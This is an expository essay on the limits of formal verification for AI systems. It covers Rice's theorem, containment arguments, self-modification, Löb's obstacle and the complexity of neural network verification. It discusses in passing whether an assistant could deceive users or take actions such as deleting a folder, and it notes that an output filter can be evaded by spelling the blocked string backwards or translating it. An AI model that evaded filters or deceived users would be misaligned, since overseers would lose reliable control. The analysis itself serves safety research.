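# Whether some questions about AI systems are unanswerable by formal methods, and what kinds of explanation might remain

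## What does it mean for a formal method to answer a question about an AI system?

Formal methods are techniques from logic and computer science that use explicit rules to derive conclusions about a system from an exact description of it. One is proving that a program always returns the right result. Another is model checking, in which a tool checks every state a design can reach. Chip designers use such methods routinely, and some programmers use them where a mistake would be expensive. AI systems now give medical advice, write software and operate people's computers, and researchers have asked whether the same techniques could establish whether a system is safe, how often it will fail, whether it is deceiving its users, and why it did what it did.

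### Neural networks and language models

A neural network consists mostly of numbers, unlike a conventional program, which consists of instructions that people write and can read. The network's basic unit, the neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It compares the network's output on an example with the output its developers want, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over enormous amounts of data. Afterwards the weights stay fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the inner workings of the resulting models remain poorly understood.

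A language model is a neural network that computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and software splits the text into them before the network runs. A surrounding program then picks a next token, appends it and runs the network again. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. Both have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a context of up to 131,072 tokens, and the larger has 116.8 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. DeepSeek (2026) reports 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4-Pro. An assistant is a language model trained further to follow instructions, often with access to tools such as a web browser.

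The weights and the rules for combining them are already an exact description of the system, which in one respect makes them a good starting point for a formal method. But a rule such as "refuse to help with poisons" isn't written anywhere among the 116.8 billion numbers, so nobody can look it up and check that it is right.

### The three parts of a formal answer

Every formal answer needs a formal model, which describes the system mathematically; a specification, which states the property in question exactly in a formal language; and a derivation from the model to the specification. A program that sorts a list of numbers is a small example with all three. The version used here comes from *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook *Software Foundations*.

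The formal model is the routine written as a mathematical function. An empty list stays as it is. For any other list, the routine sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then inserts the number it had set aside in front of the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The specification has two conditions, which must hold for every list $\ell$:

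$$\mathrm{sort}(\ell) \text{ is a permutation of } \ell \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{sort}(\ell) \text{ is in ascending order.}$$

The permutation condition is easy to forget. Without it, a routine that discarded its input and returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list is sorted.

The derivation starts by proving a lemma that inserting a number into an ordered list, by the rule above, gives an ordered list. The rest is induction on the length of the list. An empty list is in order. Suppose the routine works for all lists of $n$ numbers. Given a list of $n+1$, it sorts the last $n$ correctly by assumption, and by the lemma, inserting the first number keeps the list in order. A similar argument shows that no number is lost or duplicated. The conclusion covers infinitely many lists without anyone having to run the routine.

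Engineers can assemble the same parts for a small neural network. Stony Brook University's *What Can we Prove About Neural Networks?* (2021) describes ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which 45 networks replace a lookup table of several gigabytes. Each network has 300 neurons and takes five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. One requirement is that if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must advise a turn. The specification defines "straight ahead" as an angle of at most 0.06 radians to either side, sets numerical ranges for the distance and speeds, and expresses "advise a turn" as an inequality between the scores the network gives to its five possible pieces of advice. The requirement is easy to state mathematically because it refers only to the network's inputs and outputs.

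### Tests, proofs and verifiers

A test runs the system on some inputs and compares the results with what they should be. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) considered testing a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are $2^{54}$ possible multiplications. At a few tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years, so the circuit will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. The proof about insertion sort does this. It is short because the routine repeats one simple step, and an argument about that step applies to every repetition. Training leaves no comparable structure in a network that a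 proof could use, or at least no one has found one for a whole language model.

Attempts to prove code correct also find errors that years of use have missed. In 2013 de Gouw, de Boer and their colleagues tried to verify TimSort, the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, and could not because it contained a bug. TimSort records the ordered stretches it finds, and it relied on a rule about their lengths that it enforced only for the last three. On some inputs the rule failed for earlier stretches, the record overflowed and the program crashed. The group fixed the routine by checking the last four, then proved the new version correct in more than two million inference steps, thousands of which needed manual work. In *Proving JDK’s Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich found that Java's other sorting routine was correct, but that one of the statements programmers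 had written about it in the source code was false.

A verifier is an algorithm that checks whether a system meets a specification. It is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Neither property is enough on its own, because a verifier that rejects every system is sound and one that approves every system is complete.

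Many practical verifiers for neural networks are sound but incomplete. They compute a range that is certain to contain each neuron's value, but the range can be wider than necessary. For example, if $x$ is between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always zero and so stays below 0.5. But a verifier that handles the two occurrences of $x$ separately can only establish that the result lies between −1 and 1, so it cannot confirm that the result is below 0.5. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formally checked explanations, calls this outcome a "don't know" state.

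Exact methods avoid this but can require much more computation. In the most studied type of network, each neuron passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise passes on zero. An exact verifier may have to consider both cases for every neuron, and 300 neurons allow up to $2^{300}$ combinations, roughly $10^{90}$. Good verifiers rule out most of these without checking them individually. But according to *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), the exact problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large case. A problem is tractable if the computation needed to solve it grows slowly enough with the size of the system to be feasible in practice. It is intractable if an answer exists in principle but computing it is infeasible for systems of realistic size. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually give up completeness.

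### Four obstacles

A formal method can fail to answer a question because the question is undecidable, meaning that it belongs to a class of questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Rice's theorem shows that nearly every question about what arbitrary programs compute is undecidable. Individual questions in an undecidable class can still be answered. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it sorts correctly, but a one-page proof can show that insertion sort does.

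A question can also be intractable. The evidence is again mathematical, though slightly weaker than people sometimes suppose, because NP-completeness concerns the worst cases and implies that no fast algorithm exists only if P differs from NP, a conjecture that almost all specialists believe.

A question may have no adequate specification, though no theorem establishes this. Someone can always write a formula and prove that the system satisfies it, but there may be no formula that captures what people meant. The specification gap is the difference between the property proved and the property meant. No proof can close it, because one side of it is a person's intention. A chapter of Software Foundations quotes the computer scientist Alan Perlis: "One can't proceed from the informal to the formal by formal means."

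Finally, the formal model may leave out something that matters, which creates a modelling gap between the mathematics and the physical system in its surroundings. Joshua Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a case from his own work. Binary search finds an entry in an ordered list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. A well-known textbook contained a proof that its version was correct, and Bloch had written another version for Java's standard library. Both computed the middle position as $(low + high)/2$. This formula is correct for mathematical integers, but a computer's integers have a largest value, commonly $2^{31}-1$. When the sum exceeded that value, the result became negative and the program failed. This takes a list of about a billion entries, so nobody noticed for two decades. Mergesort, a standard sorting method, had the same fault. In 1970,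 Dijkstra had advised listing the properties of the arithmetic that a proof depends on, which lets people check assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden.

An AI system's surroundings include people, who are much harder to describe formally than arithmetic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems with proofs of safety. These guarantees require a specification, a verifier and a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and they hold only relative to that description. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models as a research goal and notes that they are still hard to construct.

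Only undecidability and intractability are mathematical results. The other two obstacles depend on what people can define and measure, so they may shrink as definitions and measurements improve, but we cannot prove how far.

### Four questions about one assistant

The obstacles are easier to tell apart on definite cases. Imagine a language-model assistant that the public uses for advice and for small jobs on their computers, and four questions about it:

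1. Can it ever output a given forbidden string on inputs of bounded length?
2. How often will it give dangerous advice in use?
3. Is it trying to deceive its users?
4. Why did it take a particular action, such as deleting a folder?

The question about the forbidden string is nearly formal, but it needs to be more precise. Most assistants pick each token at random according to the computed probabilities, and the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero. The literal answer is therefore always yes, unless the surrounding program cuts off the unlikely tokens. A more useful version of the question fixes how tokens are chosen, say by always taking the most probable one, and limits the length of the output. This version is decidable because there are finitely many inputs to try. However, with the vocabulary that OpenAI gives for its two models, there are about $10^{530}$ inputs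 of exactly 100 tokens. A machine that had checked a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{36}$. The first obstacle to establishing a no is therefore the amount of computation. Establishing a yes takes only one prompt that produces the string, which an attacker may find in an afternoon.

For dangerous advice, the trouble seems to start with the formal model. Whether a recommended dose is dangerous depends on who takes it, and how often the assistant recommends such a dose depends on what people ask. Neither fact is in the weights. The verifier *BEAVER* (2025) computes sound bounds on the probability that a language model's output breaks an exactly stated rule, prompt by prompt. Turning those bounds into a rate in use would require the distribution of prompts that real users will send and a rule that picks out dangerous advice, so the specification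 gap arises here too. Since the answer is a number, though, an estimate may be enough when a proof is unavailable. It could come from sampling or perhaps from a heuristic explanation, a formal argument weaker than proof.

The question of whether an AI assistant is trying to deceive a user has no formal specification. A false statement doesn't establish deception, because the assistant may simply be wrong, and a true statement can mislead. "Trying" refers to an aim, and there is no accepted definition of an aim in terms of weights and neuron values. Without one, even unlimited computing power would not help, because there would be nothing definite to compute.

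The answer to each of these three questions is a verdict or a number. The question about the deleted folder needs an explanation, and it is less clear what a formal method should produce. Given the prompt, the weights and a record of any random choices, the full list of multiplications and additions is in one sense a formal answer, because it is a correct derivation of the action. But it would run to billions of steps and would not help the folder's owner understand the deletion. We lack a specification of what counts as a good explanation, and any such specification has to take account of what the person asking wants to know.

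Researchers in formal verification have proposed a narrow standard for explanation. In work like *FAME*, an explanation is a set of input features sufficient for the output, meaning that if those features stay fixed, no permitted change to the others alters the result. A verifier can check whether a set of features meets this standard. For the deleted folder, the explanation might be a few words of the user's request. The owner may well also want to know whether the assistant would delete another folder tomorrow, and what in its training made deletion a likely response.

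## Do undecidability theorems show that AI safety cannot be verified?

Several researchers have argued that nobody will ever be able to verify the safety of an advanced AI system, however much computing power they have. The argument rests on a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which rules out any general algorithm for working out what programs do. Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about how much it implies about a particular existing AI system.

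### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

Rice's theorem belongs to computability theory, which studies what algorithms can do with unlimited time and memory. The field's standard model of a computer is the Turing machine, which follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. All ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete if one ignores memory limits.

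Let $\varphi_M$ be the function that a program $M$ computes. It gives $M$'s output for each input, and it is undefined for inputs on which $M$ runs forever. A property, in Rice's sense, is a set $\mathcal{P}$ of such functions. In the form that Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives it, the theorem is

$$\{M : \varphi_M \in \mathcal{P}\} \text{ is decidable} \iff \mathcal{P} \text{ contains every computable function or none.}$$

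Rice's theorem applies to the property "never outputs the forbidden string" because it depends only on what the program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't. The theorem doesn't apply to "has fewer than 100 lines", because a long program and a short one can compute the same function. An algorithm can therefore count a program's lines without contradicting the theorem.

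The proof for the forbidden string uses Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose such an algorithm, $H$, existed. Someone could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input. $D$ loops forever if $H$ returns "halts", and halts if $H$ returns "runs forever". When $D$ is run on its own text, either result from $H$ would be wrong, so $H$ cannot exist.

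Next, suppose somebody has a verifier $V$ that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it can ever output the forbidden string $s$. Take any program $P$ and any input $x$, and write a new program $Q$ with two steps:

1. Run $P$ on $x$ and discard whatever $P$ outputs.
2. Output $s$.

$Q$ gets to the second step only if $P$ halts. It cannot output $s$ any earlier, because it throws away everything that $P$ produces. Therefore

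$$Q \text{ can output } s \iff P \text{ halts on } x.$$

We could use $V$'s output on $Q$ to determine whether $P$ halts on $x$ without running either program. Since $P$ and $x$ could be anything, $V$ would solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so $V$ cannot exist. The proof for other properties differs mainly in what $Q$ does at the second step.

If $Q$ can output $s$, running it for long enough will show this. But people want a safety check to confirm that a program will never output $s$, and no algorithm can do this for every program that never does. A more intelligent verifier would not help either. Fox argues from physics that no machine, however intelligent, will compute a function that a Turing machine cannot.

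### Applications to AI

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this argument to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far more intelligent than any human. The paper considers whether an algorithm could decide if a program $R$, given data $D$ about the state of the world, will harm humans. The proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then executes a routine called HarmHumans, so it harms humans only if the Turing machine halts. This is the construction of $Q$ with harm in place of the forbidden string. A perfect containment system would have to block $R$ whenever it would harm someone and allow it otherwise, and no algorithm can do that for every $R$ and $D$.

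"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" extends the result from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine and that the world might present it with any program as input. The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. It accepts that approximate methods remain available, which in the best case would leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. It also points out that people use smartphones every day without proof that opening an application won't launch nuclear missiles.

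In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025; preprint 2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues obtained a similar result for alignment, meaning whether an AI system does what its designers intended. They suppose that a "judge" already exists, a function $J(i, o)$ that returns true if the output $o$ is acceptable for the input $i$. Even then, no algorithm can decide for every AI model whether all its outputs will satisfy the judge. They present the result as a reason to build AI systems differently, and they don't think it makes verified AI impossible.

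In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) use Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. This claim is stronger than Rice's theorem because it concerns the behaviour of each such system, whereas Rice's theorem concerns algorithms that have to handle all of them.

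### One program or every program

A developer who wants to verify an AI assistant has to check only that program, not every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made this objection to Alfonseca and colleagues. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable, even though no procedure can predict the behavior of every program.

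Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence can run any program. CSER answered that engineers could design an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. I think that answer has become less convincing, or at least harder to act on, because many assistants now write and run code.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to run a program and delete a folder when the program finishes. Whether the assistant ever deletes the folder depends on whether the program halts, as in $Q$.

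However, the developer doesn't have to solve the halting problem here. The surounding software can stop every program after ten minutes, or refuse to let the assistant delete folders at all, and either measure makes the question easy to answer. A system that can run any program may still have provable properties. Operating systems run whatever their users install, and CSER cites the verification of an operating system as one of the successes of formal methods. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine, which implies that some questions about such a system are undecidable, but not that its safety must be one of them.

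CSER goes too far in the other direction when it claims that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape, eventually halts, and writes at least as many symbols as any other halting machine with the same number of states. The best candidate with five states writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, there were about 40 five-state machines that nobody could prove would run forever, and nobody had designed these to be difficult. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases with a computer-checked proof. People solved these cases even though the general problem is undecidable, but it took them decades to understand machines with five states.

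Fox raises a different objection, that Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. Two programs may compute the same function in different ways, and the theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on how they compute it. He therefore disputes Alfonseca and colleagues' claim that Rice's theorem settles whether one can recognise an intelligent or a moral machine. His objection doesn't affect the forbidden string example, which concerns only output. It may affect the question of whether an assistant is trying to deceive its users, if the answer depends on the computation behind a statement as well as on the statement. But a property outside the scope of Rice's theorem may still be undecidable for some other reason, or too vague for the question of decidability to arise.

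### Verifiers that can answer "unknown"

The proof also assumes that the verifier always gives a correct yes or no, so it doesn't apply to a sound verifier that sometimes answers "unknown". For example, a verifier could approve a program if its text contains no instruction that produces output, and answer "unknown" for all others. Every program it approves is safe, and it runs quickly, but it is nearly useless. Better verifiers approve more programs, though Rice's theorem implies that none of them will approve every safe program.

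In the unreviewed preprint *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) try to state what is lost through this caution. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if it always matches or exceeds human ability. They argue that no system can meet all three definitions.

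Turing's program $D$ gives an idea of why. Suppose the AI system takes the place of $H$ but can also answer "unknown", in which case $D$ halts. If the system answers "halts" or "runs forever" about $D$, it makes a false claim, so a safe system must answer "unknown", and $D$ then halts. People who assume that the system is safe can therefore conclude that $D$ halts, but the system could not safely claim this. The incompatibility depends heavily on the word "always" in the definition of AGI. A system that did worse than people only on puzzles about its own answers would still be good enough for almost any purpose.

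### Building systems from verified parts

Melo and colleagues propose starting with a finite set of components and operations that provably have the desired property and preserve it. Developers could combine these in infinitely many ways, and every resulting system would have the property by construction. If developers built only such systems, they would not need to verify arbitrary models.

Their most practical example is a filter. The judge checks each model output before anyone sees it, and if the output fails, the system returns a stock answer that the judge accepts. If the model and the judge always halt, the combined system provably satisfies the judge, whatever the model does. The proof is easy because it depends on very little about the model. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the hard part is writing a judge that captures what people want.

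They also claim that if a system always halts, its alignment and other properties become decidable. This is true of their main example, a network whose input has a fixed length of $L$ bits, since one can try all $2^L$ inputs, but it isn't true in general. Suppose a program takes a number $n$, runs $P$ for $n$ steps, and outputs the forbidden string if $P$ has halted by then. This program halts on every input, but it outputs the string for some $n$ if and only if $P$ halts, so whether it can ever output the string is still undecidable. Exhaustive checking also requires a bound on the length of the input.

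### Are deployed models Turing-complete?

For each token, a language model's network performs a limited amount of arithmetic on an input of limited length and then stops, so it is not Turing-complete on its own. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), another unreviewed preprint, also distinguishes networks of this kind from Turing-complete ones. It reports that verifying an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which information passes through the layers once, and undecidable for Turing-complete architectures.

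The loop that generates text doesn't change this as long as the context is limited, because the network can then receive only finitely many texts. If the surrounding program always picks the most probable token, the model must eventually stop or repeat itself. Melo and colleagues note that, in practice, developers also cut off the output after a fixed number of steps.

External memory makes a bigger difference. An assistant that can read and write files can use them as the tape of a Turing machine, with the model as the table of rules. In 2023, the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM to an external memory and, without changing the model's weights, had it simulate a universal Turing machine, which can simulate any other Turing machine.

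Even this system is Turing-complete only with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states. If it runs without outside input, one can decide whether it halts by running it until it halts or repeats a state. Melo and colleagues accept this but point out that a million bits, tiny by modern standards, already allow $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ states. They suggest that designers should aim for closer to $2^{80}$ states. An assistant with internet access is even harder to treat as a finite machine, because it is unclear which computers to include.

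Undecidability theorems assume unlimited memory, so they apply to real hardware only as an idealisation. This idealisation is useful for agents with large memories, because checking all their possible states is infeasible anyway, but it is inappropriate for a network with a short input.

### Gödel and Trakhtenbrot

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, an unreviewed preprint from June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita argues that AI systems being finite does not solve the problem of verifying them, a response to Melo and colleagues in particular. He combines Rice's theorem with two other results from logic, and concludes that no verifier for a sufficiently general AI system can be sound, complete and tractable at once.

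One of these results, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, applies to any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs an algorithm can check. Every such system contains statements that can be neither proved nor refuted within it. Gumbau Mezquita infers that some AI systems will be safe even though their safety cannot be proved in the chosen formal system.

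No formal system that proves only true statements can prove every true statement of the form "$Q$ never outputs $s$" for arbitrary programs $Q$. This follows from the halting problem. If such a system existed, an algorithm could run $Q$ while searching through all possible proofs. Either $Q$ would output $s$ or a proof that it never does would turn up, so the algorithm would always find the answer, which is impossible. But the argument doesn't identify any AI system whose safety is unprovable. It also doesn't apply to a program that has finitely many possible inputs and halts on each. If such a program is safe, the complete record of its runs is a proof, however long.

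The other result, which Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950, concerns finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects and the relations between them, such as a set of towns and the roads connecting them. One can check whether a statement in first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists") is true of a given finite structure by going through the cases. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement, whether it is true of all finite structures. No algorithm can even list exactly those statements that are true of all finite structures.

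The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For a Turing machine $M$, one writes a statement $\varphi_M$ that describes a grid with a row for each moment in time and a column for each cell of the tape. The statement requires that the first row contain the input, that each row follow from the one before by $M$'s rules, and that $M$ halt in some row. If $M$ halts, the record of its run is a finite structure of which $\varphi_M$ is true. If $M$ runs forever, no finite grid will do. So

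$$\varphi_M \text{ is true of some finite structure} \iff M \text{ halts},$$

and an algorithm that could decide whether the negation of $\varphi_M$ holds in all finite structures would decide whether $M$ halts.

Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a safety property of one fixed finite system is decidable by exhaustive search. He replies to Melo and colleagues that this isn't enough, because a system that modifies itself may change its configuration, and a guarantee has to hold for every configuration it may reach.

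This is a reasonable demand, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem is a poor argument that nobody can meet it. The theorem applies only when there is no limit on the size of the structures. A system that has to run in a data centre with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many configurations, so the question is decidable again, though still intractable. The theorem also rules out only an algorithm that handles every statement. A proof about a particular system is still possible and can cover configurations of every size, just as the proof that insertion sort works covers lists of every length.

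### Systems that modify themselves

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's paper asks whether safety survives when a system rewrites itself. He represents self-modification as an algorithm $\Phi$ that takes the text of a program $x$ and returns the text of its successor $\Phi(x)$. With $\mathcal{P}$ as the set of safe functions, he considers the programs for which the modification makes no difference to safety:

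$$\mathrm{PRESERVE} = \{x : \varphi_x \in \mathcal{P} \iff \varphi_{\Phi(x)} \in \mathcal{P}\}.$$

He assumes that what the successor does depends only on what the original does, not on how it is written. He also assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe and has an unsafe successor, and that at least one safe program has an unsafe successor. Under these assumptions, PRESERVE is undecidable by Rice's theorem, because membership depends only on the function that $x$ computes, and some programs belong while others don't.

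He concludes from this that, given a system already known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be safe. His own example shows that this doesn't follow. He takes "safe" to mean that the program halts on every input, and $\Phi$ to be a modification after which the program runs forever on every input except 0. No successor is safe in this example, so anyone who knows that the current version is safe can immediately answer that the next one won't be. PRESERVE is still undecidable, but only because it also includes all the programs that were already unsafe, and no algorithm can identify those.

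A weaker claim does hold. For some rules of self-modification, no algorithm can predict, for every safe system, whether the next version is safe. Take a family of harmless programs, each of which stores the text of another program $P$ and does nothing with it. Let $\Phi$ turn each into a successor that runs $P$ silently and then outputs the forbidden string. All the originals are safe, and a successor is unsafe exactly when its $P$ halts. Predicting the safety of every successor would therefore mean solving the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

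But developers can choose the rule for modifications. They can allow a modification only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe, or they can keep a filter outside the part of the system that changes. The model behind the filter can then keep changing forever without the forbidden string ever getting through. Gumbau Mezquita discusses both options and objects that they sacrifice something, because a system that must supply proofs will have to forgo safe improvements that it cannot prove safe. That is a real drawback, but it is a much weaker point than his claim that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting guarantee. The filter is a counterexample to that claim.

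He also considers using one AI system to supervise another, but thinks a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must be just as general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. He overlooks the difference between finding a proof and checking one. The program that checks a proof can be short and simple even if the proof concerns a very complicated system. But somebody still has to find the proof, and nobody knows how to do that for a large AI model.

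### When a system has to trust its own proofs

A further difficulty arises if the system itself must prove that its successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose an AI system takes an action only after proving, in a formal system $T$, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$.

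The original cannot list everything its successor will do, especially if the successor is more capable, so it has to argue in general terms. The successor will take an action only if $T$ proves the action safe, and whatever $T$ proves safe is safe, so the successor's actions will be safe. The second premise is the problem, because the original reasons in $T$ and would have to prove in $T$ that $T$'s own proofs are trustworthy.

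A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. Write $\Box A$ for "$T$ proves $A$". Löb's theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box A \rightarrow A), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } A.$$

So $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions that $T$ can already prove safe. If $T$ could prove this conditional for every action, it would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, informally summarises Löb's result as the claim that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove its own soundness.

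The original can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, if $T$ can prove that system sound. But that successor can approve only one that is weaker still. Each generation could justify less than the last, which is the opposite of what people expect from a self-improving system. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle, but considered them only a partial solution to the underlying problem.

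The obstacle applies to general trust in one's own reasoning, and people face it too. Mathematicians rely on set theory without a proof from its own axioms that it is consistent. But the obstacle doesn't prevent a system or its developers from proving a specific fact about a successor. For example, if every output of the successor passes through a filter that blocks the forbidden string, a proof that the string never gets through depends only on the filter's code and how the filter is connected, not on whether the successor's beliefs are sound.

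### The forbidden string

None of these theorems rules out answering the first sample question, whether the assistant can output a given forbidden string on inputs of bounded length.

If the developer can add a filter, it is easy to prove that the assistant never outputs the string. A few lines of code can check each reply for the string before it is sent, and a proof about those lines covers the whole assistant. But the proof rules out only the exact string. The model could still spell it backwards or translate it into French, and a user who wanted the information would get it almost as easily.

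Without a filter, the question is about the network, which has far too many possible inputs to try one by one. Undecidability theorems do not settle whether there is a better method than exhaustive search, such as a proof that covers enormous numbers of inputs at once.

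## How much can be proved about a real neural network?

For small networks, neural network verifiers are much faster than trying every input because they analyze whole ranges of inputs at once. They can now settle thousands of questions about networks that classify images or advise pilots, but these questions are much narrower than whether a language model could ever write a given string.

### A network small enough to verify by hand

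Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron applies ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), the usual function that turns negative numbers into zero. The output is

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

Suppose we want to prove that $y$ is never more than 1.5. There are infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot establish this.

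The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each quantity in turn. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. This isn't enough to prove that $y \le 1.5$, so the verifier returns "unknown". The range is too wide because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once. That is impossible, since $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ can't both be positive.

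Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second neuron outputs zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, which is at most 1. If $x_2 \ge x_1$, the first neuron outputs zero and $y = x_2 - x_1$, which is also at most 1. So $y \le 1$ for every input. The bound is exact because the input $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 1$. The same input is a counterexample to the stronger claim that $y \le 0.9$.

A verifier can also split the input ranges. Halving both gives four boxes, and interval bounds show that $y \le 1$ in each. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs. But a network that takes a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving every range would give $2^{3072}$ boxes.

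Better verifiers also keep track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. For any $z$ between −1 and 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ lies on or below the straight line $(z+1)/2$. With $z = x_1 - x_2$, this gives

$$y \le \frac{z+1}{2} + \frac{-z+1}{2} = 1.$$

The two occurrences of $z$ cancel, and the proof needs no cases. This method, linear bound propagation, is not always exact. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z - \tfrac12)$ on the same range, the best straight lines give an upper bound of 0.75, while the true maximum is 0.5. These errors can build up from layer to layer. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when their ranges are too wide, but adds that they work well in practice.

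The strongest tools combine bounds with splitting, a procedure called branch and bound. They first compute bounds for the whole problem. If these don't settle it, they pick a neuron whose input could be either positive or negative, split the problem into those two cases, and compute new bounds for each. They drop any case that the bounds settle and split the rest again. With $k$ such neurons there can be $2^k$ cases, which for $k = 100$ is about $10^{30}$. Whether a verifier finishes depends mostly on how early its bounds eliminate cases.

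### Worst-case complexity

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where verifying means deciding whether some input in a given range violates a requirement made up of linear inequalities.

Turning logic puzzles into networks shows why the problem is hard. Take a list of conditions such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", where each letter stands for true or false. Finding values that meet all the conditions is an NP-complete problem. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$ outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. Adding the term $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ for each letter rules out values in between, because the term is zero only if $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle then has a solution if and only if some input makes all these neuron outputs and added terms zero. A verifier that was fast and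 exact on every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Puzzles of moderate size can still be easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 letters. Four of the 13 competing tools solved all 100.

Language models use a more complicated architecture, the transformer. In a transformer, the computation for each token draws on the other tokens through a mechanism called attention, which takes a weighted average over them. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied transformers that read a text and then accept or reject it. They asked how hard it is to decide whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. The answer depends on the length of the text and the precision of the arithmetic:

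| Length of text | Arithmetic | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Unlimited precision | Undecidable |
| Unlimited | Precision grows with the logarithm of the length | Undecidable |
| At most $n$ tokens | Any computable | Decidable; NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how $n$ is written |
| Unlimited | Fixed number of bits | Decidable; NEXPTIME-hard for some ways of encoding positions |

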